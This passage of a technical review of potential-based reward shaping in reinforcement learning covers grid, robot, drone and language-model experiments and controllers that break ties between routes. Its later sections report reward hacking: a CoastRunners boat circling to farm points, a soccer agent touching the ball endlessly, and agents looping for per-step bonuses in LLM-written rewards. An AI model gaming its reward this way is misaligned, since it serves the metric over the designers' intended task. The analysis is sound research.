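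Entering lava is still never the best choice. The discounted shaping rewards add up to exactly 1 whether an attempt ends in lava or at the goal, so the two outcomes differ only in task reward. But an untrained agent has rarely reached the goal, and it gets the shaping reward for dying immediately.

The terminal rule applies equally to both distance potentials, so it does not explain why the straight-line potential caused more deaths. A likely reason is that it also rewards the agent for approaching the lava where there is no opening.

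Lowering the potential of the cells beside the lava by 0.118 did not make the agents safer. As with the penalty on the ledge, the agent gets the 0.118 back when it leaves those cells, even if it steps into the lava. The only opening is in line with the lava, so the lower potential also discourages the agent from approaching it. The agents with the progress bonus died least often, but they never learned to reach the goal.

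### The per-step term and the constant shift

On the wall task with the narrow view, three of the ten runs with the shortest-path potential never learned the task. Their agents moved in loops until time ran out. All the agents trained with only the task reward learned it, so shaping seems to have made a good policy unreachable for some learners.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar first suspected the per-step term, (γ − 1)Φ(s'), which is the part of the shaping reward that remains when the agent makes no progress. With γ = 0.99 and Φ = −1, an agent that stays at the start receives 0.01 at every step. These rewards make almost no difference to the discounted total, but their undiscounted sum grows with the length of the attempt. Adding 1 to the potential of every non-terminal state removes the reward for standing still at the start and penalizes standing still closer to the goal. It also makes the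 shaping reward for the last step onto the goal about −0.9.

| Attempt | Discounted shaping | Undiscounted shaping | Discounted, with Φ + 1 | Undiscounted, with Φ + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal in 20 steps | 1.00 | 1.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Stay at the start for 324 steps | 0.96 | 3.24 | 0 | 0 |

The failed runs do not contradict the theorem, because reaching the goal still had the higher discounted return under the shaped reward, and training failed to find that policy. PPO's objective discounts later rewards. With discounting, reaching the goal in 20 steps returns about 1.8, including the task reward, while an endless loop returns at most about 1. Attempts that timed out collected more reward only in the undiscounted total, which was 2.51 to 2.77, compared with 2.11 to 2.14 for attempts that reached the goal.

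The 0.96 in the table is below 1 because Khabibullaev and Dandekar kept the usual potential when time ran out, instead of setting it to zero as Grześ's condition requires. With 324 steps, this changes the return by at most about 4% of the largest potential, too little to make looping the best policy.

The per-step term cannot fully explain the loops. If it had caused them, adding 1 to the potential should have stopped them, but the trained agents looped about as often as before, in 47% of tests compared with 41%. Two of the ten runs with the shifted potential still never learned. The critic may have been unable to learn V − Φ from such a small view, or the software's automatic rescaling of rewards may have interfered. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested neither idea, and the cause remains unknown. They designed the shift experiment after seeing the loops and treat its results as exploratory.

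A constant shift in the potential can greatly affect other learners. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* derives the right shift for Q-learning from the first update of the table. If all estimates start at Q₀, the first update raises an action's value only when its shaped reward exceeds (1 − γ)Q₀. With Q₀ = 0 and a task reward of −1 per step, the first update can lower the value of even a good move. Shifting the potential by 1/(γ − 1) corrects this by adding 1 to the reward for each ordinary step.

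In grid experiments with a reward only at the goal, agents learned the best policy within 250,000 steps only when the shift matched the initial values. With a reward of −1 per step, the matching shift worked in only some runs. At γ = 0.95 the matching shift is −20, so the zero-potential rule adds 20 to the reward for any step that ends an attempt, even if it ends because time runs out. Some agents kept returning to the cell where they had received this reward when an earlier attempt timed out. The same kind of reward for ending an attempt led Khabibullaev and Dandekar's agents to enter lava.

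The shift also mattered when a neural network replaced the table. In Mountain Car, a car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and each step gives a reward of -1. Agents solved this task reliably only with no shift or with the predicted shift, which gave the best policies. In Cart Pole, where each step that the pole stays balanced gives a reward of 1, any shift that raised the reward per step ruined learning.

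### A humanoid that learns to run

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* compared direct and potential-based rewards on a simulated humanoid with ten controlled leg joints. The basic reward was for following speed and turning commands, with penalties for behaviour such as jerky movements. The experimenters added three terms, for an upright torso, a body height of 0.60 metres and well-aligned legs. They either gave each term directly as a reward at every step or used it as a potential and rewarded the change in it. They trained each version ten times with PPO.

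The potential-based agents learned only slightly faster and ended with slightly higher basic rewards. The larger benefit was consistency, with a variance between runs of 0.95, compared with 1.91 for direct rewards and 2.03 without shaping. When the experimenters varied the weight of each term from a tenth to ten times its chosen value, the potential-based agents changed far less.

The robots' posture also fits the theory. The average body height was 0.596 metres with direct rewards, very close to the specified 0.60, and 0.639 metres with the potential. Direct rewards make a height of 0.60 metres part of the objective, so the robot gives up some performance to maintain it, while a potential guides the search without changing the optimum.

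However, the experimenters removed γ from the shaping term because training was unstable with it, and they note that this gives up exact invariance. The effect is easy to calculate. If the agent discounts by γ but receives Φ(s') − Φ(s), the shaping total over an endless attempt is

−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …].

The part in brackets is what the agent would receive if the designer used Φ itself as the reward. With their γ of 0.99, the agent therefore still receives a direct reward for posture, at a hundredth of its full size. This is small enough to explain why the weights mattered so little, but a very large weight would make the direct reward large again.

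### Distances that stop at walls

In a maze experiment by Trott and colleagues, a distance reward left agents stuck in a corridor. The reward was not potential-based, and agents received it only at the end of each attempt. Khabibullaev and Dandekar point out that the failure could have come from the straight-line distance or from the way the reward was given. In their own wall task, agents with the straight-line potential and the wide view succeeded in 97% of final tests, so straight-line distance alone does not necessarily make agents fail.

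Trott and colleagues' remedy, Sibling Rivalry, needs no map. It runs the policy twice from the same start and treats the end of each run as a place for the other to avoid. A run that misses the goal scores

min(0, distance to the other run's end − distance to the goal).

Suppose one run ends in a trap 3 metres from the goal. A second run that ends in the same place scores −3, while one that ends 4 metres from the goal and 2 metres from the first run scores −2. Leaving the trap therefore scores higher than staying, even though it takes the agent further from the goal. The agent learns from the run that ended closer to the goal only if that run reached the goal or the two runs ended within a set distance of each other.

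With Sibling Rivalry, PPO learned to solve the maze in all five runs. A curiosity bonus and a method that learns from failed attempts by relabelling their goals each succeeded in only one. But in long U-shaped mazes, Sibling Rivalry depended on a careful choice of the set distance.

Trott and colleagues also found that agents could get stuck even with no walls in the way. In one task, an agent moved around a 13-by-13 grid of pixels and had to switch some of them on to match a picture. The distance was the number of wrong pixels, and the agent never had to increase it on the way to the goal. But most of the pixels that an untrained agent switched on were wrong, so it soon learned to stop switching pixels at all. In a building task in the video game Minecraft, agents stopped placing blocks after about 1,000 attempts for a similar reason. These are local optima in policy space, which a map of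 the distances would not have revealed.

Designers who have a map can account for walls in the reward. *Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots* (2026) describes a walking robot that pressed against the nearest wall when its reward used the straight-line distance to the goal. Rewarding progress along ten waypoints on the known route fixed this. In *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026) rewarded a drone for reducing its shortest-path distance to the goal. According to Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 43.75% of flights at 9 metres per second succeeded with this reward, and none succeeded with the straight-line distance.

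Neither reward has the exact potential form. Zhang and colleagues use the plain difference in distance as the reward and clip it in both directions. *ScanDreamer* (2026) computes the distance from the drone's own map and limits only the gains, so flying into a dead end and back out never earns a net reward.

Luo and Cai (2025), in *Bridging Deep Reinforcement Learning and Motion Planning for Model-Free Navigation*, built a graph of collision-free routes that covers the whole space. Their agent receives a small bonus each time it gets closer to the goal, measured along the graph, than it has been before in that attempt, so going back and forth earns nothing extra. In flat and three-dimensional mazes, the trained agents reached the goal in nearly all of 200 trials. When the experimenters blocked some doors, agents with a reward based on a single planned route failed completely, while those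 with the graph-based reward still succeeded because the graph contains alternative routes.

Luo and Cai argue that their reward preserves the best policy, but the proof has a gap. The potential depends on the agent's previous minimum distance, which changes after each improvement, so the bonus for reaching a new minimum is never subtracted when the agent moves on. Devlin and Kudenko's method avoids this mismatch by using the same value for arrival and departure. The proof also sets γ = 1, while the agents trained with 0.99. The limited number of possible bonuses and the much larger reward for reaching the goal may preserve the best policy in these mazes, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

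### Potentials from the learner and from images

A designer without a map can try to learn a potential during training. In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) set Φ to η times the agent's current estimate of V*, where η is a number the designer chooses. They tested this on 40 Atari video games with a deep Q-network, which is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table. Scores improved by more than 10% in 21 games, including 5 where they more than doubled, and fell in 6. The median score rose from 45% to 60% of the human level.

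These figures probably overstate the improvement somewhat, because each is the best of six noisy averages. For each game, Adamczyk and colleagues tried six values of η, with five runs per value, and reported the best result.

Their convergence proof also does not cover these experiments. It requires η to be below (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), which is about 0.005 at γ = 0.99. The smallest positive value they tried on Atari was 0.5, about a hundred times that limit, and the best overall was about 2. When η is below the limit, the estimates converge to Q*(s, a) − ηV*(s)/(1 + η), which ranks the actions in each state in the same order as Q*.

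Some of the benefit may come from faster updates rather than from guidance. Adamczyk and colleagues proved that, for a simple learner that estimates only state values, their shaping has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by 1 + η and dividing the rewards by 1 + η. The Atari learner is more complicated, but all its runs used the same learning rate. Running it without shaping at higher learning rates would show how much of the improvement comes from faster updates.

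Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, derived the potential Φ from the choices of a small vision-language model, which can answer questions about images. The model compares pairs of images from a robot's training and picks the one that looks closer to a goal described in words. A second network learns to predict these choices, and its output is used as Φ. Müller and Kudenko scaled Φ to stay below 0.9 so that a reward of 1 for the goal remains positive after shaping.

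For seven tasks with simulated robot arms, the model's accuracy ranged from 48% for opening a drawer to 75% for opening a microwave. Always picking the first image would be right 49.5% of the time. In the four tabletop tasks, the model picked the second image in at least 80% of comparisons. Agents with the potential still did better than those with only the task reward in all seven tasks, though only slightly where the accuracy was near chance. When Müller and Kudenko instead added the learned scores directly to the reward, the errors interfered with learning in three tasks.

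Müller and Kudenko then replaced the model with an artificial judge whose accuracy they could set, and ran 20 agents at each accuracy level on a door-opening task. Agents learned faster as the accuracy rose, with a clear benefit from 60% upwards. Even when every answer was wrong, the agents eventually learned to open the door, which agrees with the theorem, since it holds even for misleading potentials. More surprisingly, these agents ended up doing better than those without shaping. Müller and Kudenko suggest that even a wrong potential may make the agent explore more, so some of the gain with a real model may not come from the accuracy of its answers.

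*Rewarding DINO* (2026) also uses a vision model as a potential, but says the guarantee does not apply because the images show only part of the state. This may be too pessimistic, because under the usual conditions the scores cancel in the telescoping sum even when the images are incomplete. Khabibullaev and Dandekar use the same argument to extend the guarantee to agents with a limited view.

### What one learner on one grid cannot show

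The effect of a potential depends on the learning algorithm, so a comparison made with one algorithm may not hold for another. *RECREG* (2026) reports results for potential-based shaping with two algorithms on the same grid world. One became slightly unstable and settled on a suboptimal policy, while the other collapsed to the safest policy, which collected no reward. A different shaping method helped both.

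Khabibullaev and Dandekar used one algorithm with the same settings for every reward. A straight-line potential might do better with more random exploration, for example. Ten runs is also a small sample when some runs learn almost perfectly and others learn nothing. On the wall task with the narrow view, the shortest-path potential lowered the average by 0.29 (95% interval 0.02 to 0.57), but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

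The shortest-path potential comes from a map that neither the agent nor its critic sees, so their design also leaves unclear whether the agents benefited from the information in the map or from receiving it as a reward. Giving the same distance directly to the critic, without shaping, would test this. The distance is also quick to compute on a nine-by-nine grid, but it may not be for a robot with many joints.

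The layout is also a limitation. Like the five-by-four room, it has no free-standing obstacle, so the agent never has to choose between two ways around one. Luo and Cai used flat mazes that do contain loops, but they report success from selected starting positions and did not search for positions where a controller would fail.

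## Tests of controllers at points where two routes tie

By the ring argument, a continuous controller without memory must fail from some starting position in any room with a free-standing obstacle. A search for such positions should begin on the tie set, where two routes to the goal are equally good. In *Hysteresis-Based RL*, de Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw (2022) tested whether trained agents fail there. They trained two agents on small tasks with a tie and started them on the tie set.

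### A circle and an obstacle

In the first task, the agent moves around a circle of radius 1 at a speed of up to 1 in either direction. The reward is minus the angle to the goal divided by π, so it is 0 at the goal and −1 at the opposite point, where the two routes tie. An agent trained with PPO learned to take the shorter way round. The experimenters then added errors of magnitude 0.1 to its measured position. The agent reached the goal from two other starting points, but when it started opposite the goal, it was still near its start after four seconds, although half a circle takes 3.14 seconds at full speed.

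In the second task, a vehicle moves forward at a constant speed of 1 and chooses among five sideways speeds from −1 to 1. An obstacle stands between it and the goal. A deep Q-network (DQN) learned to pass the obstacle on whichever side of the centre line the vehicle was on. With errors of 0.1 in the measured sideways position, the vehicle avoided the obstacle when it started 0.15 to either side of the line, but hit it when it started on the line.

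The circle agent would have trouble even with perfect measurements. The average action of a PPO policy usually changes continuously with position, so it passes through zero somewhere between the positions where the agent goes clockwise and those where it goes counterclockwise. This argument does not apply to the DQN, which picks the action with the highest estimated value and can jump from left to right. De Priester and colleagues attribute the DQN's crash to the measurement errors.

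### How misreadings cancel the turns

Suppose the vehicle updates its steering every 0.05 seconds, always steers sideways at full speed, and starts 0.025 to the left of the line.

1. The sensor errs by 0.1 to the right and places the vehicle 0.075 to the right of the line. The vehicle steers right and ends up 0.025 to the right.
2. The sensor now errs by 0.1 to the left and places the vehicle 0.075 to the left. The vehicle steers left and is back at 0.025 to the left.

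The two turns cancel, but the vehicle has moved forward by 0.1. This cycle repeats until the vehicle hits the obstacle. Much smaller errors have the same effect if the controller updates often enough.

Alternating errors are a worst case. If each error were instead an independent random number between −0.1 and 0.1, the vehicle would be more than 0.1 from the line after about three readings on average, and no error could then turn it back. With much faster updates, random errors average out, and the vehicle's mean sideways speed near the line becomes proportional to its distance from the line. The abrupt controller then acts like a continuous one with a resting point on the line.

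A smooth potential does not solve the problem. *Data-Assisted Vision-Based Hybrid Control for Robust Stabilization with Obstacle Avoidance* (Murillo-González and Poveda, 2022) applies an earlier theorem to robots that follow the gradient of a navigation function. For any ε > 0, position errors of at most ε can keep such a robot within ε of the tie set as it moves along the set. Suitable errors can even hold the robot at a saddle.

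### A stored bit and a margin

The remedy is to have the controller store the robot's direction as a bit and change it only after the robot has crossed a margin. The switching point then depends on the direction the robot comes from, which is called hysteresis. Control engineers already used such switches. For example, *Robust Supervisory Control for Uniting Two Output-Feedback Hybrid Controllers with Different Objectives* (Sanfelice and Prieur, 2013) combines a controller that works far from the goal with one that works near it.

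The method of de Priester and colleagues has seven steps, shown here for the circle.

1. Train a policy on the whole circle with an ordinary algorithm.
2. Find the tie set of that policy, which is the point at angle π.
3. Cut the circle there into an upper and a lower half.
4. Split the policy in the same way, into a clockwise and a counterclockwise part.
5. Extend each half past the tie by running its policy backwards in time for half a second. The upper region then covers the angles from 0 to 1.13π, and the lower one those from 0.87π to 2π.
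6. Train a new policy on each extended region, starting from the first policy.
7. Store a bit that says which policy is in charge, and flip it only when the measured position leaves that policy's region.

The second round of training is easier than the first, because neither policy has to learn an abrupt change of direction.

An agent at π with the clockwise policy keeps going clockwise unless a reading places it beyond 1.13π. That point is 0.41 away, so an error of 0.1 cannot produce such a reading. Near 1.13π an error may flip the bit, but this does no harm, because the counterclockwise policy also leads to the goal and the bit cannot flip back until a reading falls below 0.87π.

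With the same errors as before, the new controller reached the goal from all five tested starts on the far side of the circle, whatever the bit's initial value. It also steered the vehicle past the obstacle from all five starts on or near the line.

The published condition requires the overlap to be wider than the magnitude of the errors. This is not quite enough if the errors can go either way. With an overlap of 0.11 centred on the line, a vehicle on the line could be measured as 0.1 to the right and then 0.1 to the left, and each reading would flip the bit. A worst-case guarantee therefore needs an overlap of more than 0.2. The circle's overlap is 0.82, but the published runs show only that the vehicle's is at least 0.11.

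### Cameras and several obstacles

In *MultiHyRL*, de Priester, Bell and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test with a simulated vehicle that sees nearby obstacles in a 64-by-64-pixel overhead image. They trained it with PPO on a single obstacle for five million steps, then tested it among eight and among ten obstacles. Even without measurement errors, it got stuck in front of an obstacle from a few starting positions, as the ring argument predicts. It got stuck from many more when errors in the measured position, heading or both changed sign at every update.

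The version with hysteresis stores one bit for which side to pass on and a number identifying the obstacle it is avoiding. It reached the goal from every tested start at every error setting, though its paths were usually slightly longer when there were no errors. The obstacles in these tests were equal circles, far enough apart that the vehicle never detected two at once.

To find the tie set, the experimenters placed a grid over the possible states. Around each grid point, they simulated pairs of starts offset by the same small amount in opposite directions, and kept the point if the two paths diverged. They then repeated the search around the kept points with smaller offsets. A designer could run the same search on any simulated policy to find the starts that most need testing.

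Murillo-González and Poveda use two hand-designed potentials instead of two trained policies. Each potential excludes a region on one side of the obstacle and has the goal as its only critical point. In their simulations, the robot could switch once the current potential exceeded the other by 1%, and had to switch at 10%. The potential in use decreases both at each switch and between switches, so the robot cannot switch back and forth forever. A neural network estimates positions from camera images. The controller still worked in simulation with noisy measurements and a camera that failed to take half its pictures.

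More recent work extends the switching methods. *A Timer-Based Hybrid Supervisor for Robust, Chatter-Free Policy Switching* (de Priester and Sanfelice, 2025) adds a timer that enforces a minimum time between switches among several learned policies. *Deep Source-Seekers with Obstacle Avoidance* (Zhang et al., 2025) combines a hybrid controller with a transformer network for perception, also in simulation. No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to deliberately start a larger trained system, such as a walking robot or a drone, on its tie set.

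### The switching theorem

Montgomery and Sanfelice proved in *Hybrid Control, Morse Theory and Ivan Kupka* that a controller with one stored bit can bring every starting state to a chosen goal, and tolerate small errors, in any compact, connected, smooth space without a boundary. Examples of such spaces are the circle, the sphere and the set of a satellite's orientations.

It switches between two velocity fields. The first is −∇φ, where φ is a Morse function, a smooth function whose critical points are all nondegenerate. They choose φ so that the goal is its only minimum. The second field, which they call a "breeze", points in a downhill direction of φ at every other critical point. Close to such a point, suitable coordinates x and y give

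φ = c + |x|² − |y|²,

where c is the value of φ at the critical point. Suppose the breeze moves the state along one of the y directions, y₁, at speed 1. After a time t, φ has changed by

−2ty₁ − t².

The first term can be positive if the state starts on the far side of the critical point, but −t² soon outweighs it. The breeze therefore carries every nearby state to a point where φ is below c.

The controller uses a small ball around each unwanted critical point and a larger region around each ball. When the bit is 0, the state descends φ. If it enters a small ball, the bit changes to 1 and the breeze carries the state out of the larger region. The bit then returns to 0. By this time φ is below c, so descent cannot return the state to the same critical point. With N unwanted critical points, the bit changes at most 2N times, which is twice for the circle and six times for the satellite discussed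 earlier. For most starting states, the bit never changes.

The gap between the ball and the larger region makes the controller robust. The controller recognises a ball by its small slope |∇φ|. If the slope is k₃ at the edge of the ball and at least k_V at the edge of the larger region, errors in the measured slope do no harm as long as they are below

½ min(k₃, k_V − k₃).

On the circle with φ = 1 − cos θ, setting k₃ = 0.1 and k_V = 0.3 gives a tolerance of 0.05.

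The theorem does not directly cover a room with obstacles, because the room has a boundary. But the same construction should work there, because the saddles of a navigation function lie in the interior and its descent direction points away from the walls.

### Other ways past a tie

Without the bit, a controller could follow the breeze inside the larger regions and descend φ everywhere else. This discontinuous rule reaches the goal from every start if the measurements are perfect. However, Montgomery and Sanfelice show that at some point on the edge of each region, the breeze and the descent point in exactly opposite directions. Measurement errors that make the controller alternate between them can hold the state there, as misreadings kept the vehicle on its line.

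Random motion is another way to escape a saddle. In *Stochastic Artificial Potentials for Online Safe Navigation*, Paternain and Ribeiro (2017) studied a robot that descends a navigation function using noisy estimates of the gradient. Its steps shrink over time, but slowly enough that their total length has no limit. Suppose the estimates point in the right direction on average, always point away from nearby obstacles, and are bounded in size. If the first step is small enough, then with probability one the robot avoids collisions and reaches the goal instead of ending at a saddle.

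As stated, these conditions also allow an estimate with no noise, in which case a robot that starts on a saddle would never move. The result therefore needs noise that pushes the robot downhill from the saddle. It also assumes there are no false minima.

Noise in the motion helps because it changes the robot's actual position. A random push to either side takes the robot off the tie, and the controller then moves it further away. A misreading changes only the next command, which may send the robot back to the tie. Pushes would have to be as strong as the robot's own steering to hold it on the tie, whereas very small misreadings are enough.

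The noise in Paternain and Ribeiro's work also comes from sensors, but the average command is still correct. With alternating misreadings, the average sideways command is zero at points where the correct command is full speed. This problem can go unnoticed during training because PPO tries random actions while it learns. In the test with eight and ten obstacles, the agent used its average action instead, so it no longer had those random pushes.

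A controller can also change over time, like the planner Sawant and colleagues cite, which brings a robot near the goal from every start in rooms with round obstacles. If the controller is continuous, a fixed schedule alone cannot achieve this, because the ring argument still holds for robots that all start at the same moment. The planner must therefore contain a jump or use information about where the robot started.

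A controller with memory can also fail if its rule for using that memory is poor. Sawant and colleagues' own controller stores whether the robot is heading for the goal or going around an obstacle, and in which direction. They point out that if the robot chose its direction arbitrarily at each obstacle, some arrangements of obstacles could trap it in a closed loop. Their rules for choosing a direction and for leaving an obstacle prevent this for convex obstacles of any shape, if the robot fits through every gap.

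| Method | How it gets past a tie | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Discontinuous control | Jumps between the two directions | Small alternating errors can hold the robot |
| Random motion | Pushes the robot off the tie | No common time limit, and false minima remain |
| Time-varying control | Changes the command at each position | A continuous law on a fixed schedule still fails from some start |
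| Hysteresis | Keeps to one direction until the robot crosses a margin | Errors larger than the margin allows |

### A correct reward with the wrong policies

The reward in the circle task describes the task correctly. Over four seconds, an agent that stays opposite the goal collects −4, and one that moves to the goal at full speed, in either direction, collects about −1.57. A continuous policy without memory can only approximate the abrupt change of direction that the best policy makes at the tie.

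Potential-based shaping cannot remove the tie, since it leaves the best policies unchanged. A reward that favours one direction moves the tie but does not remove it. If the reward penalised distance travelled, and penalised counterclockwise travel twice as heavily, the tie would move from π to 4π/3. If the agent always went clockwise, the tie would be at the goal, and the agent would go all the way round again after the slightest overshoot.

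Average scores can hide this kind of failure. If the starting points are spread evenly around the circle, only about 3% of them lie within 0.1 of the tie. A designer who sees success in 97% of tests might try to fix the rest by adjusting the reward. In the circle experiment, adding a stored bit and using two policies solved the problem without changing the reward.

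## Failures of shaped rewards seen in practice

The reward in the circle task was correct, but the policies were too limited. In most recorded failures of shaped rewards, the reward itself is the likely cause. But few records are detailed enough to show whether the optimum moved, the potential had a false minimum, or the search got stuck at a local optimum in policy space.

### A bicycle, a ball and a boat

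Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

The usual explanation for the circling is that the shaped reward changed the optimal policy, but whether it did depends on the discount factor. Suppose the goal is 1,000 metres away and the agent earns one point for each metre it gains, with no penalty for moving away. Each lap of a circle then earns the circle's diameter, or 1/π (about 0.32) points per metre ridden, compared with 1 point per metre for riding straight. The straight ride ends after 1,000 points, but the agent can circle forever. Circling is the better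 policy only if the agent's discounted horizon is longer than about 2.6 kilometres of riding, and any reward for arriving raises that figure. With a shorter horizon, riding straight is better, and the circles would be a local optimum in policy space or a side effect of learning to balance.

A potential-based form would have removed the reward for circling in either case. With Φ equal to minus the distance to the goal, the agent would lose in the second half of each lap what it gained in the first. This shaping would not have guaranteed that the agent found the goal. About twenty years later, newer algorithms learned to balance a simulated bicycle and steer it to a target without any shaping.

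Ng and colleagues described a soccer agent that received a reward for touching the ball, because possession matters in soccer. It learned to stay next to the ball and touch it as often as possible. The reward moved the optimum if endless touches earn more than the goals the agent could score, as in the loop between two states. A potential of 1 with the ball and 0 without it would cancel the gain, since losing contact would subtract as much reward as regaining it adds. However, the agent would then receive a penalty of 1 each time it kicked the ball toward the goal, which could discourage an untrained agent from shooting. A potential that rises as the ball approaches the opponents' goal would avoid this.

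*Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) describes the best-known case, an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners with the game's score as its reward. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, but not for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire and crashed into other boats, but the agent still scored about 20% higher on average than human players.

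The score was the task reward, so no added shaping term moved this optimum. Adding a potential-based term to the score would have left circling in the lagoon as the best policy. If the target points were replaced with a shaping term whose potential is the number of targets currently down, each reappearance would subtract as much as the hit had added. But the targets on the rest of the course would then add nothing overall either, so the designer would need a separate reward for finishing. One could instead treat the race as the task and the target points as the game makers' own shaping, in which case the shaping did move the optimum.

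### Rewards written by a language model

Some designers now ask a language model to write the shaping term as a short program. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, tested this on 13 tasks with PPO agents. Nine were grid worlds where the agent might have to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The other four used simulated bodies, two reaching for a target and two running.

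In one condition, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the reward program once. In another, it could revise the program up to three times after short trial runs, using the results, automatic warnings and a list of common faults. The table gives success rates at the end of training on six of the grid worlds, averaged over ten runs.

| Task | No shaping | Written once | Revised | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
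| Lava with a gap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| Key and door, small grid | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Key and door, larger grid | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| Key in a corridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| Unlock a door, pick up a box | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| Four rooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Most of the faulty programs either gave the agent too many small rewards or misread the environment, for instance by treating the code for a turn as a direction of travel. A few offered bonuses too small to matter. The misreadings depended on the prompt. When Wang and colleagues described the interface completely, none of the accepted programs used an invalid action or an undocumented field.

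One flooding program gave a reward of 0.02 for every forward step on the larger key-and-door grid. The agent walked in circles and succeeded in only about 5% of attempts. Considered alone, this bonus changed the optimal behavior. With the experiment's γ of 0.99, stepping forward throughout a long attempt gives a discounted return of about 2, while an agent next to the goal gets at most 1.02 for finishing. Circling is therefore better as long as slightly more than half of the steps go forward.

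Another reward program for the same grid gave rewards of 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door and 0.01 for each step spent holding the key. Holding the key forever is worth 1, as much as reaching the goal. The agent succeeded 29% of the time in the trial run. The final revision removed the per-step bonus, set the door reward to 0.3 and penalised the agent after 60 steps without movement, and the success rate rose to 99%. These programs are not potential-based, and Wang and colleagues note that even a one-off bonus can change which route the agent prefers.

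Much of the improvement from revision came from the list of common faults. Given only the trial results, the model produced revised programs that reached 68.6% on the larger key-and-door grid and 11.5% in the corridor. When it was also given the list, but not the automatic warnings, they reached 87.6% and 70.7%. Wang and colleagues then gave three models the list and a full description of the interface from the start, and compared their first programs with their revisions on the same two tasks. Revision raised the average in five of the six comparisons, but none of the differences was significant after correction for multiple tests.

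The automatic warnings were also unreliable. One, for reward hacking, appeared when the average shaped reward exceeded 0.5 and fewer than 20% of attempts succeeded. The two running tasks have no success criterion, so the software always recorded a success rate of zero for them. The warning therefore appeared in every round, and the model removed useful parts of the reward.

This rule cannot distinguish a moved optimum from a local one, even when an agent does collect a high reward without succeeding. In a second experiment, which gives better evidence, Wang and colleagues took five of the model's rewards for the larger key-and-door grid and trained agents on each with five random seeds. The choice of reward accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation in success (95% interval 66% to 100%). This is evidence against local optima that trap only some of the runs with a given reward. However,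 a bad reward could still have either moved the optimum or created a local optimum that trapped every run. Scoring a successful policy with the bad reward would show which of these happened.

### Step rewards for proofs and tool use

Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning, often with a single reward for a correct final answer. A common method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), samples several attempts at the same problem, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

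If GRPO scores whole attempts, an exact potential-based term has no effect. Every attempt at a problem starts from the same state s₀, so with γ = 1 the term adds −Φ(s₀) to each attempt's score, and GRPO removes it by subtracting the average. For the term to influence training, developers must either credit each step reward to its own step or depart from the exact form. Crediting steps separately makes the learner short-sighted about the step rewards, like the greedy robot, so false minima and plateaus of the potential can affect training again.

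Kim and Yun (2026) scored each step of a proof separately in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*. Their model writes a proof as a series of commands called tactics, and the proof checker Lean reports which tactic fails first. In a valid proof, every tactic scores 1. In an invalid one, tactics before the first error score −0.05 and the rest score −0.1. Training subtracts the group's average success from these scores and applies each result to the first token of its tactic, in addition to the usual reward for the whole proof.

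With 64 attempts per theorem, the trained model solved 59.2% of the MiniF2F test problems. The model solved 57.9% after training on final results alone and 56.7% before either kind of training. On a second test set, ProofNet, all three versions solved about 19%.

Kim and Yun relate the scores to an ideal potential, the probability that the proof so far will lead to a valid proof. This probability rises along a correct proof and drops to zero at the first error. They do not know its value, and Lean's scores follow it only roughly, so they claim no formal guarantee. In one failed attempt at an olympiad problem, the model substituted nine pairs of numbers into the given equation and then called a tactic that could not solve what remained. The substitutions were valid but made no useful progress. All valid steps in a failed proof score −0.05, so the scores do not distinguish useful steps from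 useless ones.

They also show that any series of step scores can be written as differences of a potential, by setting Φ to zero at the end of the proof and working backwards. But this gives the same partial proof different potentials depending on what follows. Suppose two proofs with three tactics each share their first tactic, and one succeeds while the other fails at the second. Working backwards gives a potential after the shared tactic of −2 in the successful proof and 0.2 in the failed one. Φ is then not a function of the state, so the invariance theorem does not apply. One could rewrite the soccer agent's rewards for touching the ball the same way.

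In *TACO*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a potential difference to teach a model when a tool helps. The model answers questions about images and can write code to crop or enlarge them. Feng and colleagues ask the model for its answer just before it uses the tool and again afterwards, and score each answer 1 if right, −1 if wrong and 0 if missing. The reward for using the tool is the second score minus the first, which is a potential difference with γ = 1 and Φ equal to the score.

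They give two reasons why this does not guarantee policy invariance. First, the score only approximates the value of a state. Second, GRPO normalises the differences within each group and applies them to whole attempts. They also switch this reward off when the difference is negative, so that only the reward for the final answer penalises an attempt.

Another reason is that the sum begins too late. The model reasons before the first score, so that score depends on its policy, whereas the Φ(s₀) in the theorem does not. An attempt that is wrong before the tool and right after it earns a tool reward of 2, while one that is right both times earns 0. If all eight attempts in a group end with the right answer in the right format, their final rewards are equal and provide no signal, so training favours the attempts that were wrong at first. The small weight on the tool reward, 0.15 compared with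 1 for the final answer, limits this effect. The trained model also used its tool sparingly, which suggests it did not learn to give wrong first answers.

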